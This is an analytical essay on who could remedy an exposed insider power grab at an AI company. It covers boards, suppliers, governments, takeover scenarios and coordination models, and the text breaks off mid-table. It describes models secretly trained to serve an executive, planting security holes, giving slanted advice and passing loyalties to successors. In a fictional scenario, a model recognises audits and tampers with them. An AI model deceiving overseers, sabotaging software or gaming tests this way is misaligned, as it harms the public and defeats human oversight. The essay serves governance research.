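# Why exposing an AI company power grab might not trigger any remedy

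## What a remedy is and who could provide one

An insider power grab at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an attempt by people inside the company, most likely its leaders, to gain control over others or the state by using its AI illegitimately. The defences in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could take over a state with AI, are mostly ways to prevent such an attempt or catch it early. Once an attempt is caught, someone still has to act to end it, and it is not obvious who would or what power they would have to do so.

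Suppose a newspaper publishes several hundred pages of internal logs from a leading AI company. Any reader can see from them that a small team, on the chief executive's instructions, spent a year training the company's models to favour the executive's interests. When officials ask for advice, the models tend to recommend policies that suit the executive. When the models write software for government agencies, they leave security holes that only the executive's team knows about. Two former engineers vouch for the logs, but a company spokesman says the newspaper has misread a routine experiment. Unless somebody intervenes, the models will still be running the next day, the executive will still hold the credentials that control them, and the agencies will still rely on software with holes in it.

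The executive in this story has given the models a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI model, to advance one person's or group's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes loyalties that operate only after a trigger, such as a password, from those that operate in every conversation. It also distinguishes loyalties that produce one fixed act from those that let the model choose whatever would help. Once the loyalty is exposed, engineers know where to look for the damage if the logs show a trigger and a single act, but nobody can list everything the model did if it has been choosing its own actions for a year.

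An executive could also rely on exclusive access instead of loyal models, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable models, or use them without the usual limits. Either way, it matters a great deal who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

Exposure happens when credible evidence of an attempted power grab reaches people outside the group attempting it. Front-page news is the most public form, but exposure also happens when an engineer finds the logs on a shared drive or a director receives them in an envelope. Either of them may be able to act sooner than any newspaper reader.

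### Four kinds of remedy

A remedy is an action that stops the attempt, removes the people behind it from control, or undoes its results. Punishment alone does not count. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, gives criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who gets caught. A conviction three years later would not change the agencies' software, although an early arrest might count as a remedy if it cut the executive off from the controls. The insider in that paper also has only an individual's access and expertise, which fits an aggrieved engineer much better than someone who runs the whole company.

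In the newspaper case, stopping the conduct would mean that the team ends the secret training and the executive stops benefiting from the models already in use. Removing the people involved would take away their posts and, more importantly, their credentials. A third remedy would be for customers to stop using the models and for someone trustworthy to take custody of every copy of the weights. The fourth would be to reverse the executive's gains by repairing the agencies' software and reopening decisions that officials made based on slanted advice.

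A response can succeed as one of these remedies and fail as another. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, according to the chronology in eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that Microsoft opened a review, found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports, and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's services. This counts in favour of exposure, since a powerful supplier restricted a military customer after a newspaper report. But Microsoft took fifty days to end its own part in the conduct, and it reversed nothing. The unit had apparently moved the data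 out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, according to a later Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Secret loyalties in the AI models may be the hardest part of a power grab to reverse. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether developers can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger, and models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

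### Six conditions

After exposure, six conditions have to hold before any of these remedies follows.

1. People in a position to act must believe the evidence, and they may not if the company calls the logs a forgery and forgeries are cheap.
2. The conduct must break a rule, and it may turn out that no law or contract plainly forbids a company to train its models in its chief executive's favour.
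3. Someone must have authority to act, which fails if the body with the best view of the wrongdoing has no power over the wrongdoer.
4. That someone must be willing, and directors may fear for the company's value while officials fear losing a tool they depend on.
5. They must be able, and an order to shut a model down achieves nothing if the only people who can carry it out refuse.
6. They must act in time, before the point of no return (the time after which no available action by outsiders would stop or reverse the grab), and a lawsuit can easily outlast that.

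*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, though its concern is that humans will lose control of AI systems through careless delegation. It argues that institutional control requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time, and that it depends on technical control, meaning that somebody can stop the system. Authority and time appear in both lists, technical control corresponds to ability, and independence is a large part of what makes people willing to act. The paper has no separate condition that the conduct break a rule, perhaps because a person with a standing power to halt a system need not prove a breach first. The rule condition restricts some actors more than others. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, whereas a court needs a legal wrong.

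The last four conditions must also be met by one actor, or by several that cooperate. An attorney general who has authority but no engineers cannot provide a remedy with a cloud company that has engineers but does not want to get involved. But only one capable actor or group is needed, and there are many candidates. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that preventing such concentration is in almost everyone's interests, including those of most people who are powerful now and might lose out to a rival. That is a serious reason to expect someone to act, but a weaker one than the number of candidates suggests, because a single cause can stop them all. For example, nobody will act if they all mistake the logs for forgeries.

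### Who holds which lever

| Actor | Main lever | Remedy it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Dismiss the chief executive | Removal |
| Shareholders | Vote directors out | Removal, at one remove |
| Employees | Refuse to work, or resign together | Stopping the conduct |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Cut off computing power | Stopping the conduct |
| Rival firms | Offer customers another model | Withdrawal from use |
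| Regulators | Order a model off the market | Withdrawal from use |
| Attorneys general | Sue to enforce legal duties | Stopping, sometimes removal |
| Courts | Issue an injunction | Stopping or reversal |
| Legislature | Change the law | Any, but slowly |
| Executive branch | Search, seize and arrest | Any |
| Foreign governments | Close their own markets | Withdrawal within their borders |

These are the strongest forms of the powers, and the same office can have very different powers at different companies. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that the state's attorney general obtained. Under them, OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. Halting a release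 does little about a model that the executive already uses in private, but the committee can also require other safety measures.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The record is a little more mixed. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it could not make the removal last. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

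At Anthropic, an independent trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the company's prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to get the directors to do it, replacing them first if they refused, and each step takes time.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is the extreme case. Under the terms in its filing for a public listing, only holders of its class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chair. Those shares carry ten votes each, and Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that Musk holds about 94% of them. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) cites the law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who says the provision is uncommon because even controlling shareholders normally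 leave dismissal to a board they can replace. Shareholders could not easily sue either, because Mint describes a Texas rule that blocks suits by holders of less than 3% of the stock and an arbitration clause that prevents class actions. If logs like those in the newspaper case were exposed at a company with this structure, the board and outside shareholders could not remove the chief executive, even if they were convinced by the evidence and determined to act.

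Employees have no formal authority anywhere, yet at OpenAI in 2023 they helped settle the outcome within a week, in the chief executive's favour. Their influence depends on the company needing them, and that need may be shrinking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write over 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, and that they led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and approve the consequential steps. The paper is about misaligned agents, not strikes, but its figures are relevant to both. A walkout puts less pressure on an executive when agents can carry on with the work. The figures also imply that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do, which leaves fewer engineers in a position to come across incriminating logs.

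Suppliers of computing power can, in principle, hurt a company quickly. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk has written that SpaceX reserves the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but the formal announcement of the deal contained no such clause (Fortune, 2026). If the ordinary terms govern, they are 180 days and then 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, which is too slow for an emergency. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison objected that Musk alone would presumably decide what counts as harm. SpaceX is also Anthropic's rival, so it has a commercial reason to find fault, and its board cannot dismiss its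 chief executive. A chip maker's action would take effect even more slowly, because withholding new chips leaves the installed ones running.

The fastest action in these examples came from the executive branch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a licence before the company could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person, even one on its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers by the following day. The Commerce Department was an exception to Rosenbacke and colleagues' claim that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, though the claim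 may hold for hired evaluators.

The order is still an incomplete model for dealing with an insider power grab. Anthropic complied, but a company controlled by the plotters might not. Anthropic also kept the weights, and access to Fable returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). A restriction on foreign nationals would not in itself keep an American chief executive away from the models. And the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a real danger or singling out a company they disliked.

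Other public bodies have narrower powers. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who under its mission are all of humanity, but that role exists only where there is a nonprofit to supervise. Judges can grant an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but enforcement relies on penalties for contempt and ultimately on the executive branch, so an injunction does little if the executive branch sides with the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. It could stop European customers from using a disloyal model, but the weights could remain on servers in California.

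### Evidence without a case

Nobody is known to have exposed an insider power grab at an AI company, and true secret loyalties have been shown only in small models that researchers built for study. The closest real event was much milder. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this, and xAI explained that the model looked for its maker's views when asked for its own. The company then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to require independent analysis, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI fixed the behavior within about a week of its exposure, but the people who fixed it were those whom a real plot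 would have implicated, and in this case they had little reason to resist.

The evidence on what would follow a serious exposure is therefore indirect. Written scenarios end however their writers choose, and formal models of when public knowledge leads people to act depend on what the modeller assumes those people want. Laws, charters and contracts establish who has authority on paper, and technical facts about data centres and weights bear on who could enforce it. Experiments on reports of wrongdoing measure whether people believe them and are willing to act, but with far less at stake than control of a state. Boards, regulators and courts have also had to respond to lesser misconduct by AI companies. Past coups and corporate frauds provide further evidence, but the wrongdoers needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, while an executive with a loyal AI workforce might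 need very few.

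## What scenarios of an AI company takeover say about exposure

Several researchers have written dated, step-by-step scenarios of how the leaders of an AI company might take control of a country. Most of these scenarios are meant to argue for prevention, and in most of them no outsider ever gets convincing evidence of the plot. But because the events are dated, a reader can pick any one and ask what would have happened if the plot had been exposed then. The answers are guesswork about fiction and can't tell us how likely such a plot is, but they show what a writer has to assume for a plot to survive exposure.

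### A quiet takeover, July 2027 to late 2028

The most detailed story is Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads its American rivals by three to six months, and AI systems do most of its research. Its chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he turns to an AI system that never refuses requests. He has it tamper with the training of the company's models so that they secretly serve him and pass this loyalty on to their successors.

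| Date in the story | What happens | What exposure could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The executive discusses the idea with the AI system | Almost everything, but no other person knows and the system keeps no logs |
| August 2027 | He orders the tampering, and a few employees give him access on a false pretext | The board or the government could have halted the training before anyone used a loyal model |
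| Late 2027 | The President creates an oversight committee, which ends the executive's special access | The committee could have withdrawn the loyal models and turned to rival companies |
| Early 2028 | The government shuts down rival projects and gives their computing power to OpenBrain | Withdrawal would have left the country with no advanced AI of its own during a race with China |
| Late 2028 | Loyal models spread through the economy, social media and weapons software, and an ally of the executive wins the presidency | Very little, unless officials distrusted their own advisers, equipment and news |

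Kastner writes that the executive has all but won by August 2027, which is true in his story because nobody finds out. But a president who learned the truth that December would still have had a committee in charge of the company, rival models to fall back on and an army of human soldiers. A remedy therefore remained possible for some months after August, when discovery became unlikely. It stopped being possible mostly because the government itself decided to close the rival projects.

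The committee had much of what a remedy needs. It made the company's decisions by vote, reported to the President, and had already reduced the executive to one member among several. That might have been enough after an ordinary corporate scandal. The committee achieved nothing because its members did not know what they were supervising. They also took advice from the loyal model, which persuaded a few ambitious members not to seek more control over it.

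The nearest thing to an exposure comes in early 2028, when rival chief executives suspect the head of OpenBrain and demand to test the company's model with their own AI systems. The government agrees, but the model recognises the tests and interferes with them, so the results come back clean. Officials attribute the rivals' continued suspicion to envy, which is partly right, and the clean results now count against the accusers. Officials also won't consider giving up the most capable AI while China is close behind, so better evidence might have changed their beliefs without making them more willing to act.

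In a comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader objected that slightly biased advice and social media feeds would not give a CEO that much power, and that anything stronger would be obvious to the people losing out. The reader argued that the plot would then amount to fairly blatant misconduct followed by a giant cover-up. Kastner replied that an AI with only the political skill of the best humans would already have a good chance if it was well informed and could coordinate its influence on everyone at once. The reader accepted that wildly superhuman political skill would probably be enough. If the reader is right that people would notice a less skilled AI's manipulation, a real attempt will probably be exposed at some stage, and the outcome will depend on how people respond.

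Kastner also mentions a variant that requires neither complete secrecy nor an AI that can fool its testers. The executive shapes the document that describes how the models should behave so that the models end up loyal to him, though the text never quite says so. Some employees notice, but they are either loyal to him or feel powerless to intervene, so this exposure inside the company leads to nothing.

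### A leak with two endings

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, does include a public exposure. The public learns that OpenBrain's newest model appears to be working against the company. This exposes a disloyal model rather than an insider power grab, but the same outsiders have to respond.

In the scenario, a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo setting out the evidence in October 2027. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of the model. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The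 chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes to keep using the model with extra training and monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

Two changed votes would have reversed the decision, and in the scenario's other ending the government partly nationalises AI development in time. In August officials had agreed with the company on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. So the committee had the authority and probably the means to stop the model, but a majority did not want to. Logs in which a chief executive orders the models to serve him would be much better evidence than a set of odd test results, and they would give the public someone to blame. But a guilty executive would fight harder than one who only wanted to keep a product running.

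### Why refusal might stop mattering

Kastner drew heavily on the Forethought report of April 2025, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why a plot might no longer need many accomplices. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Exposure works largely by telling such people what they are helping to do. If AI systems do the work instead, the leader loses very little when people learn the truth and refuse to help. 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would have no force once machines carried out all economic and military activity.

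"AI-Enabled Coups," a Forethought report, identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Only secret loyalty depends on concealment. In one example, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. The media protest and officials resign, but the judiciary lets him go ahead. With exclusive access, outsiders may know who controls the best systems without knowing what those systems can do. The risk factors also reinforce one another, because an openly loyal workforce inside a company could build secretly loyal models for everyone else.

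In another of the report's scenarios, a company's AI systems replace all its employees and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company then builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break it up. The chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state. The government had authority and was willing to use it, but it lacked force, and it discovered this only when its attempt to break up the company set off the seizure of power. The report covers the period of factory building only briefly, though. Anyone could presumably have seen the factories going up, and officials who acted then would have faced a company with no drones.

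### Dependence without weapons

In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a company called Apex AI takes power without any fighting. It automates AI research in 2029, with competitors only months behind. The US government fears China, so it merges all American AI development into a classified project called Project Fortress. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Exposure would have helped most at this stage, when officials could still have picked another supplier.

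In one scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. The President proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause an economic collapse and let China take the lead, and the proposal is dropped. Proof that those models favoured Apex might have saved the proposal, but less advanced models cannot detect the bias, and citizens who ask AI advisers about the merger are mostly using products of the two companies that want it. By 2035 the companies' systems filter news analysis, government briefings and personal advice, so any exposure would have to pass through them. The executives could seize the council but see no need to.

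Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, describes a similar dependence in policing and defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, they will need AI to stop people who use AI for fraud, hacking or murder. If one company's models are far better than all others, police and soldiers will have to rely on that company. If officers then learned that the chief executive controlled those models, they would have to investigate him using either the same models or inadequate ones.

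### When it becomes too late

These cases help clarify when the point of no return comes. Outsiders can pass it without knowing that a grab is under way, so it can come before the exposure, as it does in the break-up story. It also depends on what alternatives outsiders still have, which is why the closing of rival projects matters so much in Kastner's scenario. And it may come at different times for different remedies. In late 2027 the committee could still have withdrawn OpenBrain's models, but it would have struggled to trace and reopen every decision people had made on the models' advice.

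In a military takeover, the chance to stop the plotters by exposing them ends suddenly, once they command enough force to prevent their own arrest. In an interview for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it would be enough if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, because the country would then face a fait accompli. But he expects a company to find this difficult, because armed forces will use hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors and security staff will be looking for flaws in them. The plotters might need years to gain control of enough systems, and exposure during that time could still lead to ordinary arrests.

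An economic takeover may have nothing to expose. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) imagine three American companies that control about 85% of the global market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules in late 2027, the companies jointly warn that they might cut services or leave, and after months of negotiation the EU weakens the rules. In 2028 the companies make similar threats to American states. Legislatures keep all their formal powers and could use them whenever they were prepared to accept the damage. That damage grows every year, though there is no single date after which it is too late to act.

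Governments might also lose their motive to act. Hadshar said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that natural resources provide roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. That may be because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, in which case other old democracies could cope with large AI revenues. Or it may be because 30% is a fairly small share, in which case a government that drew most of its income from AI companies would have little reason to confront them over a scandal.

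The political version keeps elections, so in principle voters get a regular chance to provide a remedy. Hadshar worries that biased AI systems would help parties choose their candidates, while people without jobs would vote for whoever offered the best handouts. Voters gradually lose their chance to provide a remedy as they lose every source of information that does not depend on the plotters. In Kastner's ending, the executive's dominance becomes a joke, then a meme, and finally a fact that everyone accepts. By then, even a true and well-documented exposure could tell people little that they had not already got used to.

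### The authors' odds

Members of the AI Futures team personally guess that there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves. Someone who gives an AI takeover an even chance would have to halve these figures to get the overall odds. The figures also leave out plots by small groups, which would raise them.

Davidson told AXRP he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate a 30-year horizon. He reasoned that a coup requires perhaps two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technology then working, each with a chance of about 40%. Together these give 16%, which he treated as roughly in the same range. He then wondered whether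 the answer should be higher, since heads of state as well as companies could attempt a coup. His estimate and the AI Futures range concern different events, so their overlap does little to confirm either. Neither separates plots that stay secret from plots that succeed after exposure, and only the second kind would show that exposure is not enough.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Kastner's scenario depends on one company having a commanding lead, and he accepts that a takeover becomes harder if several teams stay close to one another in capability. Rivals that were nearly equal would help at almost every stage after an exposure. They could check the accused company's models with tools of similar quality and supply models to replace them. Davidson suggests that two companies could audit each other's systems for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI could control a military robot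 while the other's could shut the robot down.

Cotra notes that the leading companies are currently within a few months of each other, but warns that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could amount to a far larger gap in capability. In the Kastner and 80,000 Hours scenarios, the government absorbs the rivals because it is afraid of China. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, three close competitors act together when a regulator threatens them all. Rivals therefore make exposure more effective only if they still exist when it comes and would gain less from cooperating with the culprit than from its fall.

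Kastner also assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they want, while nobody else can reliably tell what those goals are. He admits that these assumptions are in tension, because a company that cannot read its models' goals can hardly be sure that it has set them. Davidson's partial answer is that the plotters would know what they had trained and could prepare the model for the auditors' tests, while keeping better tests to themselves. But he points out that this secrecy may not last, because someone might invent a new test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights. That would be in time to stop a slow political or economic takeover in its middle years, but perhaps useless against a military one.

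If the first assumption fails, the executive may be wrong about whom the models serve. The AI Futures Project essay observes that an AI that is loyal to him and an AI that is using him look the same from outside. This could deter a cautious plotter, but Davidson doubts that it would deter many, because a company that has decided to release a model has already accepted some risk that it is disloyal. The uncertainty also complicates the response to an exposure, since those responding could arrest the executive and find that the models carried on without him.

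The wide interest in preventing a takeover also counts in favour of exposure. 80,000 Hours expects voters, civil society and the media to try very hard to keep their power "if they are able to tell what's going on", which a convincing exposure would let them do. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government should be able to prevent insiders from making AI systems loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from acquiring bad goals of their own. But the measures he has in mind, such as early transparency and tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, have to be in place before the tampering starts. In his story, a government that became concerned only in late 2028 would depend on the executive's models for its advice, weapons software and much of its news.

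## Models of when public knowledge leads people to act

People can fail to act on a fact long before they get used to it. Suppose every director, supplier and official who reads the logs in the newspaper case believes them and wants the chief executive gone. If only one cloud company cuts off the AI company, it loses a large customer, and it stops nothing if the models can run elsewhere. If only one agency stops using the models, it loses its software. Each would act if it expected enough of the others to act, so each may wait for a sign that they will. Social scientists have modelled this situation for decades, mostly to study rulers, coups and riots.

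### When two must act together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits only if doing so benefits him, which it does only if the citizens would resist together. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) turns this model into a laboratory game between a leader and two other players. When the leader robs a player, the victim loses 6 units but the leader gains only 3. Either player can pay to challenge the leader, but the robbery fails only if both do.

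If the leader robs both players, two outcomes are stable. Either both challenge or both stay quiet, because each does what they expect the other to do. The players know the same facts in both outcomes, and only their expectations differ. A cleverer leader robs one player and gives the other one unit of the takings. The second player now does better by keeping quiet, and the victim can foresee this, so nobody challenges. At an AI company, the favoured player might be a government agency that gets excellent models cheaply while the executive's plot harms somebody else.

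Weingast's solution is to repeat the game. The two players can then agree to challenge the leader for robbing either of them, and a player who stays quiet even once permanently loses the other's help. With the laboratory payoffs, this agreement holds if players value a unit in the next round at more than a quarter of a unit now, and the leader then never robs anyone. But the agreement depends on further rounds, and there might be none after a successful power grab. A favoured agency that understood this would have a different reason to resist, since the executive would soon have no need to keep favouring it in return for its silence.

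In laboratory experiments, repetition helped less than the pact would suggest. When Cason and Mui regrouped players at random after each round and did not let them exchange messages, leaders robbed someone in 92.5% of the later rounds. The rate was 67.4% when the same three people played together for fifty rounds, and it fell below 45% when the two responders could also send each other private messages. One reason repetition did not help more was that leaders retaliated. In one version of the game, a favoured player challenged the leader alone in the first round nine times, and eight of those times the leader made that player the next victim. When the experimenters hid which responder had challenged the leader, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

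The participants were mostly students playing for a few dozen dollars, so the percentages are weak evidence of how company boards would act. The retaliation result probably applies better, because an executive whose models handle a customer's email could learn early who was planning to resist. The results also offer some support for exposure. Leaders seldom tried to rob both players at once, but when they did so in the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated them 69% of the time. A power grab that plainly threatened everybody would resemble those rounds more than the ones in which the leader had bought an ally.

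### What exposure adds

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends the problem to a large number of citizens, where removing a ruler requires some minimum number of them to protest. Even if all of them can see exactly how much the ruler takes, there is an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, where he takes everything and nobody protests. A lone protester would end up worse off and change nothing. Better equilibria also exist, but if citizens see only how they themselves have fared, and small protests go unnoticed, only dictatorship remains an equilibrium.

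The strongest theoretical argument that exposure matters is that it can turn private suspicions into common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. If ten directors each receive incriminating logs anonymously, they may all be convinced and still do nothing, because none of them knows that the other nine have read them. After a front-page story, each director knows that the others know, but still doesn't know what they will do.

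Fearon argues that regular elections help with this second doubt, because a ruler who cancels one gives every citizen the same signal on the same day. Several hundred pages of logs are a worse signal, because readers can disagree about which part is scandalous. An executive's refusal to hand over the models' credentials by a published deadline would be a much better one. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish wrongdoing collectively only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment, and that a clear public rule can supply it. So without such a rule, even a board that needs no legal breach to dismiss its chief executive may hesitate, because the directors want to know whether suppliers and officials will see the dismissal as justified.

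These models all concern rulers with no higher authority over them. A company's chief executive is normally subject to a government, and if that government is willing to use its police, far fewer people need to coordinate to stop him. The models therefore apply fully only if the government is unable or unwilling to act, or is itself one of the players waiting for others to act.

### Making the outcome look settled

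If people act on what they expect others to do, whoever controls those expectations has an advantage. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of military coups on this idea, using interviews about coups in Ghana and data on attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most officers want to end up on the winning side without shooting at fellow soldiers. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that plotters therefore seize the broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but it becomes true when officers believe it and fall into line.

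An exposed executive could try the same thing without disputing the logs, by announcing that the board has reviewed the matter, that the company's largest customers are staying and that the government has full confidence in him. A supplier that was about to cut him off might then conclude that it would be acting alone. His opponents can also use this method, by making a joint public statement under their own names. Singh observes that a general who shows his face on television persuades people because he would be unlikely to take that risk if he expected to lose. He also notes that Twitter spreads information quickly but privately, so each reader learns the news without learning who else has seen it. News that an AI assistant selected for each reader would presumably have the same problem.

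The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. The Turkish rebels of 2016 seized a major television station but lost after the president reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, suggests that a message may succeed only where people already doubt the government's legitimacy. If she is right, an executive people trusted before the exposure could bluff more easily than one they already distrusted. The comparison with coups also slightly overstates the executive's position, because an officer who backs the loser may be shot, whereas a cloud company loses a contract and so can follow its convictions more often.

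### One missing actor

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much can depend on a single person. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted. Granovetter uses a crowd of 100 people, but a crowd of ten shows the same result.

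Suppose four directors, three agencies and three suppliers will each act once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9 in that order. The first director publicly demands the executive's suspension. The second, whose threshold is 1, joins her, which is enough for the third, whose threshold is 2. The fourth director follows, then the agencies stop using the models, and finally the suppliers cut off computing power, so all ten have acted.

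Now suppose that the second director's lawyer advises her to wait for one more person to act, which raises her threshold from 1 to 2. The first director acts as before, but the second and third directors are now both waiting for two people to act, so nobody else does. A journalist comparing the two cases would probably call the industry principled in the first and complacent in the second, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and the other nine actors are exactly as willing as before.

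In general, the share of people acting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting now, and the process stops when the share acting no longer changes. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread of the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He also drew random crowds of 100 from an imaginary city whose residents' thresholds are evenly spread. Slightly more than half of these crowds produced either no rioter or one, because they happened to lack somebody at the bottom of the scale.

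The same evidence could therefore bring down one executive and leave another in place because of something as small as a lawyer's advice. Nobody can measure people's thresholds for acting in advance, since people may not know their own, and nobody can infer them from the outcome afterwards. OpenAI's staff quickly gathered signatures for their letter in November 2023, which shows that a fast coordinated response is possible at such a company, but we can't tell from that speed how close the letter came to stalling at its first few names.

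Ten institutions can also coordinate more easily than a crowd in a square. The second director can call the third and agree to act together, and if she realises that her own move would lead the rest to act, she has a good reason to go first. People can also make conditional promises, such as a letter that the organisers publish only once 200 colleagues have signed. In a small group that can talk freely, gaps of this kind should be fairly easy to close. Coordination becomes difficult again if the members distrust one another or if the executive can read their messages.

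### Multiplying the six conditions

A simple calculation helps show how much protection many possible responders provide. The probabilities here are all illustrative. If each of the six conditions (belief, a broken rule, authority, willingness, ability and time) has an 80% chance of holding for a given actor, and the conditions are independent, that actor succeeds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

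If four such actors are independent and each can provide a remedy alone, the chance that all of them fail is 0.74 to the fourth power, or about 30%. That leaves about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. This calculation supports the optimistic view, and adding more actors raises the chance of success further.

But some conditions hold or fail for everyone at once. If the logs were taken for forgeries, for example, nobody would believe them. Whether the conduct broke a rule depends largely on the same few laws and contracts, and the point of no return is often the same for everybody. If the state protects the company, regulators, prosecutors and government contractors may all become unwilling to act. The table keeps each actor's chance at about 26% and changes only how much the four actors have in common.

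| Illustrative assumption | One actor | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions at 0.8, nothing shared | 26% | 70% |
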